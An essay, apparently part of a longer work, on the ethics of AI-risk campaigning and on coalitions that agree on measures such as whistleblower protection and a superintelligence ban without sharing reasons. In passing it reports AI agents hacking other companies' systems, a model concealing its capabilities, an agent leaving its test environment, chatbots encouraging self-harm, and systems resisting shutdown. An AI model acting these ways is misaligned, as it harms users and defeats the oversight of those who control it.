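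Masley also argues that people who make extraordinary claims have to be especially reliable about ordinary ones. A listener can't easily check whether AI might end civilisation, but she can check whether each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. If she catches a campaigner repeating that false claim, she has a good reason to doubt the larger one. Masley adds that a movement that recruits people with bad statistics will fill up with people who don't mind them, which is a serious weakness if its main work is judging uncertain evidence. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A reader replied that people make things up about effective altruists however careful effective altruists are, and that it is hard to show that honesty is rewarded in public debate. Masley's argument about recruits is plausible, but he offers no data for it.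 Even so, campaigners should stop repeating a false claim whether or not anyone has shown that honesty helps their cause.

A campaigner who refuses to use weak claims still has some strong ones. Debate Arguments, a guide for debaters, calls electricity bills the best argument for a moratorium. On the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, the price of guaranteeing enough power rose nearly tenfold in two years, and the guide attributes most of the increase to data centres. Masley believes that residents who knew all the drawbacks and benefits would usually allow data centres to be built. That may be true in some places, but it depends on who pays for the power and who gets the tax revenue, and residents can reasonably say no even after reading the correct figures.

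### Saying it outright

Some organisations avoid this difficulty by leading with extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it became a bestseller. Soares has argued that listeners react badly when speakers seem embarrassed by the danger, and much better when they treat it as a sensible thing to worry about. ControlAI, a campaign group with a very small staff, warns politicians directly about extinction and has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public.

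These results conflict with the message tests less than they seem to. A book can sell well even if only a small part of the public is keen to read it, and a politician in a private briefing can ask questions, unlike someone reading a short text. Backing a campaign also carries little political risk for a parliamentarian until there is a vote. But the results do suggest that some people outside AI safety will listen to a plain warning.

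More people may now be willing to listen to warnings about extinction. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported that for years politicians mostly could not safely say that AI could cause human extinction. It cited the response to Coxon from Senators Sanders and Cruz, and from over 100 million accounts on X, as a sign that this had changed. Attention on X is weak evidence of agreement, since people also share things they find ridiculous. Even so, a campaigner who decided in 2023 not to mention extinction because it would end the conversation should check whether it still would.

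A campaigner who speaks plainly also doesn't have to remember what she has told whom, and nobody can embarrass her later by revealing her real views. But her fear may still rest on a bad argument, however open she is about it.

### Andrew Ng's complaint

Andrew Ng objects to the lack of openness among campaigners who test for whatever turns people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He compares groups that spread whatever fear works to oil companies that, by his account, spent years stirring up fear of nuclear power. As a result, he says, people burned more fossil fuel and millions died early from air pollution.

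His complaint is partly right. If a group tests eleven harms and campaigns on whichever scores highest, the public can't infer from its choice which harm is worst. But people often take a campaign's choice of subject as the judgement of those who have studied the matter, and a group that knows this should explain how it chose.

But testing messages isn't deceptive in itself. A charity may test five true descriptions of a famine and send out the one that raises the most money. Ng could read about the British tests because the results were public, whereas the oil companies' motives in his comparison were not. He also agrees that AI in warfare, lost jobs and harm to children deserve serious attention, so the campaigners he criticises would be talking about real problems whatever their motives.

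Campaigners didn't create most of the anger either. *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) responds to people in the industry who blame "doomers and poor messaging" for public hostility. It argues that people have good reason to be angry about inequality, electricity bills, layoffs that employers attribute to AI, and companies that trained their systems on artists' work without consent. The local reasons that opponents of data centres give support this, since people in 49 states are unlikely to have got their concerns about their own electricity bills from a messaging campaign.

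Ng's earlier advice was better. In his newsletter, The Batch (2024), he wrote that other people's motives are hard to guess, so he would rather argue about what a policy would do. He also encouraged people to be open about their own motives, and said he strongly favoured the AI community and open source. His 2026 letter says that he now also considers whether opponents are consistent or are just promoting whatever will sway the public. It is fair to check for consistency, but doing so doesn't show whether a data centre harms a river. Ng also says in the letter that hampering data centres will hurt the environment, because they are very efficient for the work they do. That doesn't follow, since an efficient data centre can still use a great deal of power for work that nobody would otherwise have done.

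### Borrowing the language of catastrophe

People whose main concern is present harm can also invoke a fear they don't share. Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies is "the greatest existential risk facing society today". Their essay is about inequality, lobbying and money in elections. They don't argue that any of this will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, and they complain about "hyperbolic discussion" of superintelligence.

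They aren't lying. Saul's definition of lying excludes hyperbole, and the essay gives its reasons so openly that a careful reader will see what they mean. But the phrase gets some of its force from a danger they think others exaggerate. They could replace it with "the greatest threat to democracy" without losing anything they had argued for. Someone who believes that concentrated power could become permanent might justify the stronger word, but she would have to argue for permanence herself.

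Senator Sanders's bill does something similar, but milder. It presents a list of statements as warnings about the "catastrophic consequences" of unchecked AI. Hinton's estimate fits that description, but the list also includes the news that Mark Zuckerberg is building a data centre the size of Manhattan, which is not a warning of catastrophe.

Companies have a stronger reason to be careful, because they often ask for something when they mention distant risks. Suppose an AI company cites the danger of extinction to ask for a law that requires expensive tests of powerful models. The law might also burden rivals that give their models away, which is one of the motives Ng listed in 2024. Voters who learned this could still support the law if independent researchers thought the tests worthwhile, but voters who had relied on the company's word would have to reconsider. The company should therefore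 disclose how the law would affect its rivals before somebody else does.

It is harder to show that a particular company is insincere. Schneier and Nathan Sanders note that political committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of a New York primary. They conclude that both firms profit from the idea that their products are enormously powerful. But two rivals that sincerely disagreed about regulation would also fund opposite sides.

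A company can mislead people by changing the subject, too. Suppose a reporter asks an executive whether his chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm herself, and he talks movingly about the need to prepare for superintelligence. Even if everything he says is true and sincere, he has left viewers with the impression that he answered the question.

### What a speaker owes her audience

The woman at the council meeting doesn't have to open with her worst fear, but she owes her neighbours accurate details. If she says the data centre will raise their bills, she should know roughly how much and where the figure comes from. If the evidence on water is weak, she should leave water out, even if it would win people over.

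A campaigner should tell people her actual reason when it affects what she is asking them to do. Someone signing a petition about electricity prices can judge it without knowing why she wrote it, but someone who gives money to her group or lets her negotiate with a company needs to know how she would use the money or which offers she would refuse. She should also give her reason to anyone who asks for it directly.

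If she does bring up extinction, she should admit which steps she can't show. She may believe that fewer data centres would mean slower progress in AI, and that slower progress would give researchers time to make it safe. But the company might build in the next county, and the delay might be a matter of hours. She could say something like this:

"This building will probably raise our bills, and I've brought the utility's figures. But I worry more about where AI is heading than about my bill, so I'd oppose the building even if they paid us. I can't promise that stopping it here would make anyone safer."

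Some of her neighbours might trust her less after that and want somebody else to negotiate with the company. They would be right to, because she has told them she wouldn't accept the deal they want.

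## Coalitions that agree on measures and not on reasons

Someone who worries that AI could cause human extinction can sign a petition against a data centre alongside neighbours who have never worried about it. She wants to slow AI and they want lower bills, but nobody is deceived as long as everyone knows this. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without settling why it is right. For example, two judges may both rule for a tenant, one because she thinks the lease was unfair and the other because he thinks the landlord broke it.

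Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that people who worry about near-term AI problems and people who worry about long-term ones cooperate on measures they both support, even when their reasons differ. They set two conditions. The partners must face a practical problem that can't wait, and their disagreement must be hard to resolve, either because nobody will find a decisive answer soon or because they have no time to argue it through. If they could settle it quickly with the right data, they should do so.

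The only link such a coalition needs between its members' concerns is a remedy that addresses both. Suppose a nurses' union and a safety group both support a law to protect employees who report dangerous AI. The union is worried about hospital software that misses infections, and the safety group is worried about a model that conceals what it can do. Neither has to believe that missed infections lead to human extinction, or that the two faults have the same cause. If the safety group is wrong about extinction, the union still has the law it wanted.

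American campaigners formed a coalition like this in 2025, when Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) describes a campaign by child-safety, consumer and AI policy groups. A joint letter published by NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, listed discrimination and deepfakes alongside the industry's "unpredictable safety risks". The partners all wanted senators to reject the same proposal, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors had also opposed it, so we can't tell how much the coalition contributed.

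Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements have limits. The agreements can be brittle, because partners who never examined their reasons may not know what would end the alliance. They are also a stopgap, and partners who stop arguing too early may miss a policy that both would have preferred. A careless agreement may consist only of vague principles, such as that developers should act responsibly. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, because the partners give up their debate about principles and still get no policy.

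The first condition is also harder to meet than it was in 2021. It was very hard then to settle how capable AI would become, but some of the sceptics' claims have since proved false. The two sides now have more to gain from arguing about capability, even while they cooperate.

### Thirty-three principles from New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute organised a much broader agreement in 2026. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that faith groups, unions, conservative media figures, progressive campaigners and AI researchers wrote a declaration over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. The individual supporters include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The organisations on the signature page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) range from the American Federation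 of Teachers to PauseAI.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34. Its five themes are human control over AI, the danger of concentrated power, the human experience (including childhood and family life), individual freedom, and the accountability of AI companies.

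Six of the principles are mainly about catastrophe. They include a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, an off switch for powerful systems, and a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. About a dozen address present harms, including all seven principles on the human experience. Those seven include labels for AI-made content and tests of whether chatbots make users suicidal.

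Most of the other principles could serve both concerns. Companies would have to describe their systems honestly, for instance, and make it possible to find out why a system caused harm. One principle covers both dangers in a single sentence, which would allow criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. A few principles, such as the one against government bailouts, have little to do with either concern.

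The principles are a list, so a reader can accept one without accepting the others. The preamble is more of an argument, in which the institute warns of a "race to replace". Machines replace people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles", and this concentrates power in institutions that answer to nobody. This causal claim is a short version of the argument about gradual disempowerment.

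But the preamble doesn't explain what would drive people from one step to the next. A teenager who prefers a chatbot to his friends isn't, by doing so, helping to put a machine in charge of a ministry. The "then" may mean only that one step comes after the other.

"Replace" also has several meanings here. A chatbot can replace a friend, a machine can replace an accountant, and the preamble mentions a fringe that wants to replace humanity. Dawn reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told reporters that superintelligence could by definition replace every human job. Someone can object to chatbots replacing friends without agreeing that the other kinds of replacement are likely.

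However, only the institute signed the preamble, which gives its account of where AI is heading. The signatories "agree with the spirit of" the principles, so a union leader can support the rules without accepting that account. The institute blurs this distinction a little by writing in the preamble that a broad coalition "rejects this path".

The supporters have openly given different reasons. In the announcement, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, said that companies had harmed children and were about to eliminate jobs and concentrate power. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project" to supplant families. The campaign group Ekō, in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), asks people to sign the same text on the grounds that billionaires are using the world as a laboratory.

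Aguirre's statement doesn't mention extinction, though his organisation exists partly to prevent extreme risks. The same announcement describes the institute's purpose, so he is hardly hiding this. But a parent who read only his quotation would only partly understand why he wants her support.

The Declaration's main weakness is the one Stix and Maas warned about. A legislator could write the off switch or the labels into law, but the principle that "AI development should prioritize solving real problems" would hardly constrain anyone. Even the principle on superintelligence is open to dispute, since it doesn't specify how many scientists would have to agree or who would judge whether the public agreed.

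### The assembly and the bill

Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the launch of the Pro-Human AI Coalition on 15 September. The coalition promises to make AI "safe, democratized, and fair". Its plans include coordinating policy, designing its own AI architecture and campaigning with messages "proven to move people from concern to action". These plans could be useful, but they don't commit the coalition's members to any particular law.

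The Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington the same day. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists speakers including Senator Sanders, Bannon, union leaders, an archbishop and the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. According to Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted executive action and said the United States must cut China off from American computer chips.

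Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI should slow down but proposed different measures. This is almost the opposite of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on measures but not on reasons. A president could threaten to cut off China's supply of chips to get a treaty. But if he meant to withhold the chips whatever China signed, China would have less reason to sign.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had already announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

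The sponsors' reasons are nearly all about losing control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, they cite AI agents that hacked into other companies' systems, the danger of new biological weapons, and developers' unkept promises to stop if their models became unsafe. They don't mention jobs, children or electricity bills there, though Sanders warned at the assembly that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs.

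Whether the bill would protect those jobs depends on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, defines the term to include systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, as well as any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". If a court read the second part narrowly, today's models would stay on the market and employers could keep using them to replace staff. A broad reading might ban models that millions of people already use at work. A union that supports the bill to protect jobs should ask the sponsors which reading they intend.

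Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on 1 December Sanders and Casar were still promoting the ban, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a law to slow development instead. People who agree that AI is dangerous and want it to slow down therefore still have to choose between these measures.

### A clean-water group takes up superintelligence

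Food & Water Watch campaigns for safe food, clean water and a livable climate, and its reasons for supporting the moratorium on data centres fit that purpose. In its appeal *Congress*, the group says that data centres raise electricity bills, strain water supplies and burn more fossil fuel. It warns that AI in the United States could use more water than 18.5 million households.

Food & Water Watch gives a very different reason in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, its September appeal for the Sanders and Casar bill. The appeal opens by citing scientists who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10 per cent. It mentions data centres in only part of one sentence and doesn't list water among the harms. Yet the letter that supporters send to Congress ends almost identically to the group's older letter about data centres, with a request for "an immediate halt to this rapidly increasing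 threat". The threat in the newer letter is AI that nobody can control.

In November, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) called on political leaders to take charge of advanced AI, which they said threatened the economy, democracy and the planet. The group published their article, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, under its data centre campaign.

This is frame extension, since the group has widened its platform beyond food, water and climate. If it did so to recruit people, extinction was a strange choice, judging by the message tests, in which the environment did much better. We can't tell from the appeals whether the group hoped to reach people alarmed by the September warnings or whether its own staff had become alarmed.

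The September letter connects the old concern to the new one through a shared opponent, blaming "the exact same people" for both. An essay in Common Dreams offers progressives a better reason to take up advanced AI: a disaster could undo everything else they have won. This reason doesn't require any link between a data centre's water use and extinction, but it applies equally to nuclear war, so it doesn't explain why a water group should work on AI rather than nuclear war.

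The two reasons would also lead the group to accept different settlements. Data centres that ran on clean power and recycled their water would resolve most of the group's older complaints, but not its fear of superintelligence. If Congress banned superintelligence but companies kept building data centres for ordinary chatbots, the rivers would be no better off. Members who give money for clean water can reasonably ask which campaign the group would drop first.

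### Seven measures compared

A coalition's prospects depend on what its measures do for each partner. In the table, a measure serves a concern directly if it could itself prevent or repair the harm, and indirectly if it gives someone else information or a reason to act.

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Indirectly: others learn of a fault | Indirectly: others learn of near misses |
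| Outside testing before release | Directly, if testers look for harm to users | Directly, but only for models that companies plan to release |
| Liability | Directly: victims can claim compensation | Weakly: no payment can undo extinction |
| Whistleblower protection | Indirectly: staff can report hidden harms | Indirectly: staff can report hidden dangers |
| Hiring-bias audits | Directly, for job applicants | Hardly at all |
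| Limits on data centres | Directly, for local bills and water | Uncertain: companies may build elsewhere |
| Ban on superintelligence | Weakly, unless it covers today's systems | Directly, if governments can enforce it |

A coalition should be strongest on whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Both sides need information that companies would often rather keep private, and neither has to give up much to get it. They still have to agree on what to report. According to a 9 March notice on the Future of Life Institute's website, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Such a form could help a parent whose son's chatbot encouraged him to harm himself. It would be no use to an engineer who had seen an agent leave its test environment, so the safety side would need a second form.

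The partners could disagree about when to test AI systems. Public Citizen, a consumer group that signed the Declaration, wants companies to prove that AI products are safe before the public gets them, and cites discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy. Testing before release would suit that purpose well. But OpenAI had never released the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, so a test before release would have come too late. People who fear loss of control need tests during development, which cost companies more and do less for consumers. The Declaration provides for both, with tests for chatbots and an earlier review of highly autonomous systems.

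People with either concern could support liability, but it addresses present harms better than catastrophe. A company that expects to pay for every false accusation of fraud its software makes has a reason to check that software. But it can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that would cost a thousand times its value than one that would just bankrupt it.

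A civil rights group and a safety group could agree to support both audits of hiring software and a ban on superintelligence. Because the audits mainly help the civil rights group and the ban mainly helps the safety group, this would be a trade of favours, and they should describe it as one. If companies offered to accept the audits in return for dropping the ban, the civil rights group would have to choose between its ally and the people it represents.

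Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after using a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for "a bad AI law". This is encouraging for the coalition, but Garcia also wants Congress to protect children from AI, so a bad AI law would hurt her own cause. An ally who would lose nothing from the trade might accept it.

PauseAI's American branch accepts members who worry about AI for any reason, provided they support its proposed solutions, according to its organising director in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that he expects such alliances to fill with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and gave data centres' water use as an example. Partners can back the same law without agreeing on every water statistic. But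 one partner's false figures can discredit a joint campaign, so they should at least agree to correct one another.

### When the partners share an opponent

Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from work on solar geoengineering, argued in 2023 for a much broader alliance. In Futerman's view, people in AI ethics and AI safety face the same problem, because a few companies make decisions that affect everyone and nobody holds them to account. If language models are just "stochastic parrots", the companies use talk of superintelligence to excuse the harm their products do. If superintelligence is close, the companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, Futerman argues, people should slow the companies' research, reduce the hype and increase public scrutiny. Futerman points out that a smaller coalition held back the development of solar geoengineering for years.

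Futerman goes beyond appealing to a common enemy by claiming that the companies' unaccountable power causes both kinds of harm. That would be a shared-cause link, and a reasonable one where companies cut corners. But taking power away from them wouldn't solve the problem of how to control a very capable system. Distrust of a company is also a poor guide to how dangerous its product is. In Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, separates the two when she says that people can't trust the industry's billionaires but should take the danger seriously.

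A reader objected that a shared opponent doesn't make the size of the risk irrelevant. Wind farms harm some wildlife, but most people don't oppose them for it. If the risk from superintelligence is tiny, it might make sense to address AI's present harms with specific remedies and keep developing AI for its benefits. Futerman replied that the argument was for people who already think the present path is too dangerous, and that their reasons for thinking so make little difference to what they should do.

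The reply works for cheap measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, which are worth having whether the risk is large or small. It doesn't work for expensive ones. The think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the Sanders and Casar bill because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs. Suppose that a long pause would delay medicines that would have saved two million people. With eight billion people alive, and leaving aside future generations and every other cost or benefit, the pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least

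2,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00025

or one in 4,000, to save as many lives as it cost. (Both the pause and the two million are invented.) Someone who thinks it would reduce the chance by one in 100 should support it, and someone who thinks one in a million should not, even if they are equally angry with the companies.

Another reader worried that allies would stop saying what they believed for fear of seeming strange to one another. Someone else replied that this was probably a real drawback, but that partners also bring knowledge that no group has alone. They are more likely to learn from each other if each publishes its own estimate of the danger and its reasons, even when the estimate embarrasses its allies.
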